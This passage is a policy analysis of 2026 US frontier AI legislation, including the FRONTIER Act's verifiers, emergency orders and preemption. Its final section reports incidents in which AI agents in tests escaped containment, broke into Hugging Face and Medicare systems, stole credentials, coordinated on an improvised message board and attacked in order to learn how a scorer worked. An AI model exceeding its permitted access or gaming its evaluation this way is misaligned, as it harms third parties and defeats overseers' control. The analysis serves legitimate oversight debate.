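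Rozenshtein suggested that some individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop hacking tools. That would support restricting those answers, but to justify cutting off all foreign access, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block them. Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible on its face, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law clearly covered it already.

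A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A developer that loses sales every day has good reason to negotiate rather than sue, so officials could use a legally doubtful power several times before a judge rules on it.

### What the suspension shows about borrowed powers

The government can take a released model offline within hours, without an AI statute. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the government's action the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic's control of access to its models provided one here, but export controls could not have recalled weights that a developer had already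 published.

A power designed to keep technology from foreigners is also poorly suited to preventing misuse. If Anthropic had been able to check citizenship, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 throughout the suspension. But the ban covered some of Anthropic's own researchers, who might have helped fix the problem.

The procedure put almost the whole burden on the developer. The Commerce Department did not have to prove anything to a judge before the models became unavailable, and Anthropic then had to satisfy the department to restore access. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that CAISI was the office that made such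 assessments.

Without a published standard, it is hard to rule out favouritism. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the suspension. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to control other companies' models with similar hacking ability. But Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which suggests the administration's concern extended beyond one company.

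Since the suspension, a company can still refuse the voluntary access in Executive Order 14409 without breaking the order, but it has to consider that it might receive a letter like Anthropic's. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the order's process.

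Anthropic said in a statement on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe model deployments through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Of the two relevant texts before Congress that month, the Senate's contained no such power and the House's came close to it only indirectly.

### S. 3952 and a legal footing for CAISI

S. 3952, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026, a bill by Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell, would establish CAISI in law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the director would oversee evaluations of American AI systems and those of foreign competitors. A statute would make it harder for a future administration to abolish the centre, but the centre's standards would still be voluntary.

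The Great American AI Act, the House draft of 4 June, borrowed text from S. 3952 for its section on CAISI. That section would forbid any federal, state or local government from using information a company shared with CAISI to regulate the activity it concerned. This protection might persuade companies to hand over unreleased models, but it could also prevent regulators from acting on what CAISI's testers learned if they found a serious danger.

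### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan added mandatory duties for developers to this voluntary core. Their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would give CAISI its $100 million a year and let it charge fees to large developers and their auditors.

The draft uses the familiar threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, but adds a revenue test. A "frontier developer" must have trained a model above that threshold, or begun to, and must have had more than $50 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. A developer with more than $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has the heaviest duties. The revenue test exempts small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet on sale could train a frontier model and have no duties under the draft.

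Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model no later than its release, including the results of its risk assessments. They would also have to tell CAISI about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day, the amount that S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, had set as its minimum.

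The draft's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out some of the danger that Mythos had revealed. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention". If a criminal directed a model step by step through an attack on a water utility, the attack would apparently not count, however much damage it did. A model's help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons would count even if a person directed it throughout.

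### Licensed auditors and court orders

CAISI would license private verifiers, the IVOs described earlier. Each large developer would have to hire one within a year of enactment and undergo an audit every six months. As under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate and whether it obeyed the law and its own framework.

If a verifier later learned something that overturned an earlier finding, it would have seven days to report this to CAISI. The developer would then have seven days to respond, and the verifier would have to sign an opinion on whether the response was adequate. Within 21 days of the verifier's report, the developer would have to describe what action, "if any," it had taken. That wording suggests the draft would require little of the developer after a bad audit.

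Because developers would choose and pay their verifiers, a lenient verifier might win more business. CAISI could discourage leniency by revoking the licence of any verifier whose approved models turned out to have inadequate safeguards. Lawsuits would not add pressure, because verifiers would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*).

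The US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who had opted into receiving incident reports, could ask a court to order a developer to comply with the transparency section. A judge could presumably hold back a model until its developer had published the required report. A judge might also stop a release that broke the developer's own framework, since the law would require the developer to follow it. A company that promised not to deploy a model above a certain level of risk would then be easier to stop than one that had promised very little. The Commerce Department could narrow that difference by writing rules on risk thresholds and the minimum quality of frameworks.

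It is much less clear whether a court could stop a model just because a verifier thought its safeguards were inadequate. According to DLA Piper, a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Attorney General. But Bullock, who studies AI law at LawAI, concluded that a developer could hire a verifier, open its records and perhaps never have to act on the verifier's advice. The draft would therefore have produced better evidence about dangerous models than existing law does, but created no clear power to keep them off the market.

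### Why Bullock called the draft net-negative

Bullock thought the safety provisions were the best federal framework proposed so far. States had passed similar transparency laws, but he argued that they lacked the staff and authority to make them work. California cannot realistically require more than a bare outline of a safety framework, and Bullock said xAI publishes little more than that. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors. The draft would give the Commerce Department that power, and the work would build federal expertise before a crisis made it necessary.

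He still opposed the draft as written because for three years it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, frontier or not. The draft defined development as what a company does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so its reach is uncertain. Bullock expected courts to consider a state law's effects as well as its stated subject. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, a power federal law reserved to federal regulators. Similarly, a state law on chatbots for children might fail if companies could obey it only by changing how they trained their models.

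He worried even more that preemption would block future state laws. As models became more dangerous between 2027 and 2029, he expected states to pass laws that would have been politically impossible in 2026. This is the weakest part of his argument, because nobody knows what the states would have done. CSIS found that the states' most demanding proposals had failed so far. If that continued, the states would give up little by accepting preemption, and even a modest federal law might be worth having.

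The draft's timetable strengthens Bullock's argument. Developers would not have to publish a federal safety framework or hire a verifier until a year after enactment, and these duties would lapse after three years, so they would apply for about two years. The sponsors' summary mentions no similar delay for preemption. If preemption began at once, California could lose its requirement for safety frameworks up to a year before the federal one took effect.

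Bullock said he would accept a narrower exchange, in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports replaced state rules on the same subjects. He also wanted clearer enforcement of audits and protection for employees who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken. Trahan's office signalled that it might make both changes.

### The opposition and the sponsors' answers

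Safety groups also attacked the draft's preemption of state laws. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a federal ceiling. His group had started an advertising campaign against preemption in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts days before the draft came out. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states.

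Labor and industry groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors had included several provisions for workers, one of which would require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment".

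Obernolte and Trahan answered in a joint article that AI risks cross state lines and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." That is a good argument for a national minimum, but a minimum would let California keep stricter rules. Their co-sponsor Erin Houchin gave a reason to block stricter state rules when she said, in a statement quoted by FedScoop, that a patchwork of fifty state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete with China while doing little for consumers.

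Trahan's office also argued that the federal government could run transparency and audit rules better than the states, and that state attorneys general would still help enforce them. It acknowledged that the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data, which goes beyond catastrophic risk. Both sponsors stressed that they had published a draft so that they could change it.

The draft had little chance of passing unchanged. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers doubted the draft would get out of committee. Obernolte and Trahan reworked the draft's frontier safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July.

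## July 2026: how the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, kept the June draft's safety frameworks and outside verifiers, narrowed its preemption of state law, and added a power to switch off a dangerous model. Developers still would not need approval before releasing a model. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. Bullock, who had opposed the draft, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable reactions from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

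### Three tiers of developer

The bill covers every company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can pass the threshold by continuing to train an older model. The two higher tiers depend on money, totalled across the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
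|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | The above, plus registration, a safety framework, a yearly compliance audit and summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | All of the above, plus continuing assessment by an IVO |

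The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an analysis from the Canary Institute for AI Policy.

The June draft would have exempted a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale. Under the FRONTIER Act, such a laboratory would have some duties as soon as it started a large enough training run. But a company must pass both the spending and revenue tests to move up a tier, so one that had spent $12 billion and earned nothing would stay in the bottom tier and would not need a framework, audit or IVO. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, wants either test to be enough for the top tier. That would improve the bill, because spending is a better guide than revenue to what a laboratory can build.

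A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the system and could raise any of the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The bill tells the Under Secretary to take account of more efficient algorithms, which is odd, because they are a reason to lower the compute threshold. A dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall below the threshold, as critics of S. 2938 had warned, and Congress would have to pass another bill to cover it. The ban on lowering thresholds does protect small firms from an official who wants to expand the programme. King would let the Under Secretary move the threshold either way, and would also cover models that score high enough on tests of dangerous capabilities.

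### What developers would have to do

A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration, which it would renew every year. To register, the company would only have to list its names, offices, main owners and contact people, and pay a fee. Although this resembles a licence, the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse registration because a model is unsafe. The specific penalty for not registering would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is very little for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

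Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they decide which capabilities are too dangerous, test for them, protect model weights and choose whether to deploy a model or use it internally. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for these frameworks, which is the closest the bill comes to a pre-market standard. The requirements might include certain tests before deployment, and a developer that skipped them would be breaking the law. It is unclear how far the Under Secretary could go. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", and most items on the bill's list concern how a company reaches its decision rather than what it must decide.

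If a developer's framework ruled out a release, the developer could also change the framework and then release the model. The new framework would have to meet the minimum requirements, and the developer would have up to 30 days after the change to publish its justification.

Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework. Neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The company would have to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

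Every frontier developer, whatever its size, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, and the results of the risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework. A developer in the lowest tier does not need a framework, so it may have no assessments to report. If a developer releases a model confidentially for security reasons, it can send the report to the Under Secretary and publish it later.

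Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in the June draft. The 72 hours would start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

An incident can count even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads "loss of control", which the bill does not define, as including any model that breaks out of its testing environment. It also says the Under Secretary would have no power to investigate and would see only what developers volunteered. That criticism is fair for the lower tiers but goes too far for very large developers, because the Under Secretary could order a new assessment after an incident and demand the IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials.

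Finally, large developers must send the Under Secretary a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, unless they agree on another schedule. Below the top tier, these summaries, which would contain the company's own assessment of its models, are the only regular reports that could alert the government to a dangerous model before its release.

Breaking most of these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who had opted in to receiving the reports could sue. Either could also ask a court to order compliance.

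### How IVOs would get and lose a licence

To become an IVO, an organization would give the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could license the organization only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed met the bill's risk standard. Expert panels could advise on these decisions.

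Each very large developer would then choose an IVO. The bill does not set the IVO's fee or say who pays it, but presumably the developer would. The bill bans linking pay to results for the yearly compliance audit but not for the IVO's work, even though the IVO has the harder job. The Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and could add the ban there, but Congress could just as easily put it in the bill.

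An IVO could ask for unredacted records, access to computer systems and interviews with staff. The developer could impose security rules to protect its secrets, as long as they were narrow. The IVO would have to report at least every six months, list any serious limits on its access in the report, and send it to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.

After a report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has a week to give its opinion on whether that is enough. The Under Secretary must have both the developer's response and the IVO's opinion within 30 days of the original report. The bill penalises a developer for not responding, but has no clear penalty for a developer that responds by saying it will do very little.

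The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO misled the government about its plan, seriously departed from that plan, lost its independence, neglected its duties or relied on obsolete methods. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified fails the risk standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This exception gives IVOs a strong reason to put their warnings in writing. It might also encourage them to recommend every safeguard they can think of, which would make the important warnings easier to miss.

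As in the June draft, IVOs would be largely immune from lawsuits. Only people physically injured in a catastrophe, or the families of those who died, could sue, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. An IVO that had met its legal obligations would be protected even from those claims.

### Could anyone measure the standard?

A model passes the IVO's benchmark if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This can be written as B > pL, where B is the expected benefit, p is the chance of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and L is the loss that catastrophe would cause.

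This test is weak. In the earlier example, a $50 million safeguard would remove a 0.1% chance of $100 billion in damage. If the model is worth $2 billion to the public, it passes without the safeguard, because its value far exceeds the expected harm of $100 million. It would still pass if the chance of disaster were 1.9%, which would raise the expected harm to $1.9 billion.

In Shavell's analysis, a company should buy a safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs. The FRONTIER Act instead compares all of a model's benefits with all of its catastrophic risk, so a developer can skip cheap precautions and still pass if its model is valuable enough. Very large developers have, by definition, earned more than $5 billion in three years, and their models will often have large benefits. The test becomes strict only when the possible harm is enormous. The same $2 billion model would fail if the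 chance of a pandemic causing $10 trillion of damage were above 0.02%. Congress could make the standard stricter for smaller catastrophes by also requiring any safeguard that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

The inputs are hard to estimate. The bill does not specify whose benefits count or what the IVO should compare the new model with. If customers could get most of the same value from last year's model, the new one might add only $200 million in benefits, and the highest acceptable chance of a $100 billion disaster would fall from 2% to 0.2%.

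The probability of disaster is even harder to estimate. Testers can find out whether a safeguard breaks under attack and whether a model helps an amateur with a dangerous task, but not easily how many people will attempt the task after release or how many will succeed. One competent IVO might put the chance of disaster at 0.1% and another at 5%, and with $2 billion of benefits they would reach opposite conclusions. Comparing money with lives is a smaller problem, because federal agencies already put a dollar value on preventing deaths when they write road-safety rules.

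Even without a reliable value for p, an IVO could notice a missing safeguard, compare a company's precautions with those of its rivals, and check whether test results support the company's claims. It would probably also recognise a model whose risks were obviously out of proportion to its benefits. The bill requires the Under Secretary to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for assessments. These could replace some of the guesswork with specific tests, and much of the real standard would then be in the regulations.

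Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill leaves AI companies to do this cost-benefit analysis themselves. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, expects that to weaken enforcement. For very large developers, the bill does have an outside IVO make the judgment, but the developer first decides whether to release and does not need the IVO to agree. In the lower tiers, nobody outside the company has to apply the standard.

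### Following one release

Suppose the company whose model might help an amateur break into a water utility's network is a very large developer, the law is fully in force, and the company's IVO sent in a report on 1 February.

The company finishes training the model on 1 March, and its staff begin using it without needing outside approval. Over the next few weeks the company runs the tests in its framework and finds the hacking problem. The June draft's definition of catastrophic risk would not have covered an attack directed by a person. The FRONTIER Act adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the definition but does not define the term, so the danger could count if the model offers help that is not publicly available and the damage could be large enough. The company has to consider the results under its framework, and it decides that its safeguards will hold.

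On the morning of 1 April it publishes its transparency report and releases the model. It has not broken any rule in the bill. The IVO's next regular report is due by 1 August, four months after the release.

The IVO might find the problem sooner, because it has continuing access to the company's records. If it decides in mid-March that its February findings no longer hold, it must report this within seven days. The company then has a week to respond, and the IVO has another week to say whether the response is adequate. The company can release the model at any point during this process.

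Under the bill, only an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary or a court injunction could stop it. A court could issue an injunction if the company had broken one of the bill's rules, for example by ignoring its own framework or letting its registration lapse.

The bill therefore has no waiting period. It can delay a release while the company runs its own tests and writes a report, but most leading developers already do both. The IVO makes its assessments on its own schedule, at most six months apart, so a model released the day after a report could be in use for almost six months before the next scheduled one. An IVO may report more often and could time an assessment to a launch, but the company would not have to wait for it.

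This fits the sponsors' stated aim. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promised to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". ARI replied that developers have a strong incentive to release risky systems, and that Congress should think harder before leaving release decisions to them.

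### The emergency order

The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could do this before release, and it is the bill's only direct power to keep a model off the market because it is dangerous.

The bill defines the trigger for its emergency power loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers any model that poses such a chance today, even if no disaster is approaching. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning. Congress should settle this before a Secretary has to, because the literal reading would turn an emergency power into a general power to restrict risky models.

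The process has two stages. The Secretary can start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.

The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase. Federal contracting rules use it for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low bar. An officer chosen by the Secretary may run the hearing.

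To keep the model offline for longer, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew the order only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Every order must include the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met or the danger has passed.

Courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional claims. The federal district court in Washington then has exclusive jurisdiction and can overturn the final order only if it is unlawful or arbitrary. Anthropic's models were under government restrictions for less than three weeks in June. Under this bill, an order that short could begin and end without a judge deciding whether the evidence justified it. But Anthropic would have received the government's reasons in writing, the conditions for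 lifting the restrictions, and a hearing at which the government had the burden of proof.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order would cover modified versions of the model and, by default, new models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not apply to unrelated people who have copies of published weights.

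The bill would make this process the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could not use an export-control letter for that purpose. It might still use one for a smaller danger, or for a danger it described as a problem of foreign access, so officials could face fewer limits when the threat was less serious. *Congress moves at tech pace* also points out that the bill does not explain how the Commerce Department would work with the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, which would probably be involved in a real emergency.

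The Secretary also has to learn of the danger before using this power. The power covers every frontier developer, but only IVOs must warn the Secretary, and only around five developers would have an IVO.

### When each part would start

Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Preemption, the emergency power and the duty to publish transparency reports begin |
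| 28 August 2027 | Rules on frameworks and IVO licensing are due, along with a confidential system for incident reports |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers must have a published framework, an auditor and a registration |
| No deadline | The Under Secretary licenses the first IVO |
| One year after that licence | Very large developers must have an IVO |
| Up to six months later | The first IVO reports are due |

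If the Under Secretary issued the first licence on 1 March 2028, about six months after the rules were due, developers would need an IVO by 1 March 2029. The first reports could arrive as late as 1 September 2029, two and a half years after the bill became law. A late rule or a shortage of qualified applicants would delay the reports further. The bill provides no funding for the new office, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, although registration fees would cover the cost of the register.

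### What would happen to state law

The bill's ceiling would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, including ordinary tort law, along with rules on how businesses use AI and laws protecting children.

The clause seems to preempt existing state laws as well as new ones. It bars states from enforcing these laws as well as adopting them, which would make little sense if it spared every law already on the books. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although King describes it as preempting "new" state rules, which might suggest that existing ones are safe.

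On that reading, California's requirement for safety frameworks would stop applying on 1 March 2027, a year before the federal requirement began. ARI criticises this gap and the lack of an end date for preemption, which the June draft would have limited to three years. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. That seems clearly right, because developers already comply with the state laws and keeping them for another year or two would add little burden.

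ARI also fears that courts will apply the clause to ordinary safety laws for patients and consumers. The text gives some support for this. Most of the clause mentions catastrophic risk, but the part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the failure of a safety measure. That wording might cover a state law requiring developers to report injuries from medical AI. A court could read the part more narrowly because its heading refers to "frontier AI". Congress could remove the doubt by adding the word "catastrophic".

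Preemption could also outlast the federal duties that are supposed to justify it. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if a court struck down the transparency rules, for example because they forced companies to speak, the ban on state laws could remain. It attributes this risk to the lack of a severability clause. But an ordinary severability clause would not help, because under such a clause courts keep the rest of a law when they strike down one part. Congress would need to specify that preemption ends if the federal duties do.

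Trahan has not released the full text of the November revision that would turn this ceiling into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Are private verifiers a good idea?

King mainly argues that Congress should not write today's safety tests into law, because they will soon be out of date. Licensed verifiers could change their methods as models change, while the government decided who was qualified and whether the results were good enough. The verifiers could also hire people a government office would struggle to attract, such as former engineers from AI companies. The idea goes back at least to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete to meet goals the government sets.

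This is a good argument for flexible methods and outside experts. CAISI also has a $10 million budget and no director, so the government probably couldn't do the job alone next year. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, another supporter Trahan's office quoted, thought outside evaluation would build expertise quickly and show how companies use their models internally.

The argument that competition will make verifiers careful is weaker. King writes that no developer wants an IVO that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but those preferences reward speed and low prices, and a lenient verifier could still win the most business, as it could under the June draft.

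Esther Duflo and three other economists studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment, some factories got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

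The FRONTIER Act has one of these protections. The Under Secretary may order a further assessment to check an IVO's findings, and could have another IVO do it. But the developer still picks the IVO, and the bill creates no central fund. An IVO would have roughly five possible clients, so losing one could take away a large part of its income. Requiring the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether IVOs are independent would help Congress notice a problem but would not change who hires the IVOs.

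King also relies on the threat of losing a licence. That threat would work against an IVO that lied or ignored its plan, because the Under Secretary could discover this from the records. It is less effective against an IVO that is too lenient in judging the risk of rare disasters. Like the regulator in the earlier example, such an IVO could approve 50 models and probably still have a clean record.

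Some critics worry about the opposite problem, too few verifiers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter, warns that a handful of licensed organizations would become a bottleneck that protects established companies. It asks how long a developer could survive a refusal, but under the bill as introduced, an IVO cannot refuse a release, so a shortage would mostly delay reports. A shortage could still hurt a growing company, which would have 90 days to hire an IVO after entering the top tier and could be fined if none could take another client. The newsletter also reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer considers outside audits insufficient and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

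Government reviewers would not depend on developers for their income, but they would have the problems described earlier, including a lack of staff and a tendency to be cautious. Congress could combine the two systems by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs to developers and pay the IVOs from a fee on the industry. This would keep the outside expertise but stop developers from choosing their own IVOs.

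### Acting before the danger is imminent

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promoted the verification model, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more tools to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers, but it has an interest in seeing its own idea adopted.

The bill does have this gap. Suppose an IVO finds that the safeguard on the hacking model fails too often, but no attack seems imminent. The IVO can recommend a fix and say publicly, subject to redactions, that the company's response is inadequate. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check for changes. If the company still does nothing, the bill gives no official a clear power to make it act unless the risk becomes imminent or the company has also broken its framework or the federal minimum requirements.

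A bad report may embarrass some companies into fixing a problem, but the companies that most need to be forced are those that have already decided to accept the embarrassment.

A modest solution would let the Under Secretary order a developer to carry out an IVO's recommendation by a set date, with fines for refusing and a quick appeal. The order should come from the Under Secretary because courts are wary of laws that let private organizations give binding commands. The developer could still release its model while it made the fix. If Congress also let the Under Secretary delay a release until the fix was ready, that would be a limited form of pre-market approval, applied only to models with a known problem. Developers might then become less open with their IVOs, because any weakness they revealed could delay a launch, although the bill's access rules would make it risky to hide one.

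The bill had not advanced by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). His co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted the committee to take up the bill in September. Subramanyam also wanted to add rules on keeping models contained, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

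## Summer 2026: what the AI agent incidents showed about testing before release

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. No customer was using those agents. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release.

The victim, Hugging Face, runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, the agents ran their own code on dozens of its servers, took credentials and copied some private data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research. They counted about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. These agents exchanged more than 70,000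 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve.

The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in six of them a Claude model had entered real systems, belonging to three organizations. In the most serious case, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a malicious software package that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it.

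In the third case, on 19 June, an OpenAI agent given a task about medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

### Harm before any release

A rule that applied only at public release would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI was never going to release the prototype. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model in July. The error matters because, under most pre-market proposals, whether the model was released would determine whether the law applied.

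The incident supports MIRI's complaint that S. 2938 would not require developers to disclose anything before using a model internally. The FRONTIER Act does somewhat better because its safety frameworks must cover internal use.

Supporters of a check at release can still point out that some of the models involved had commercial versions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's cases involved Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. A reviewer who examined those models before release might have seen the same behaviour. But the agents in the tests ran without the safeguards that customers get, so the reviewer would have had to decide whether to judge the models with or without those safeguards.

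These tests pose a problem for supporters of compulsory testing. The companies ran most of them to find out how dangerous their models were, with safeguards reduced so that the results would show what the models could do. S. 2938 would make the Energy Department do similar work, with attacks at least as strong as real ones. If Congress orders more tests like these without containment rules, it could cause more incidents. But the companies would run many such tests anyway, and a law could require them to secure the testing environment first. Anthropic has accepted that testing environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in.

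### Who knew, and when

| Incident | When it happened | Developer identified it | Developer told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's three cases | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

OpenAI had chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced it to the hacking test, but OpenAI's technical report says the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. The attack began two weeks later. Hugging Face discovered it and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents.

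The Medicare case had two delays, and they need different remedies. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the intrusion, during a review of billions of test and training runs. It then took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. A reporting duty would have shortened only the second delay, because OpenAI could not report an intrusion it had not found. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force and the intrusion had counted as a critical safety incident, a 72-hour deadline counted from 12 August would have fallen on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI wrote. The June draft's 15-day limit would have fallen on 27 August. To shorten the first delay, Congress would have to require developers to monitor their tests.

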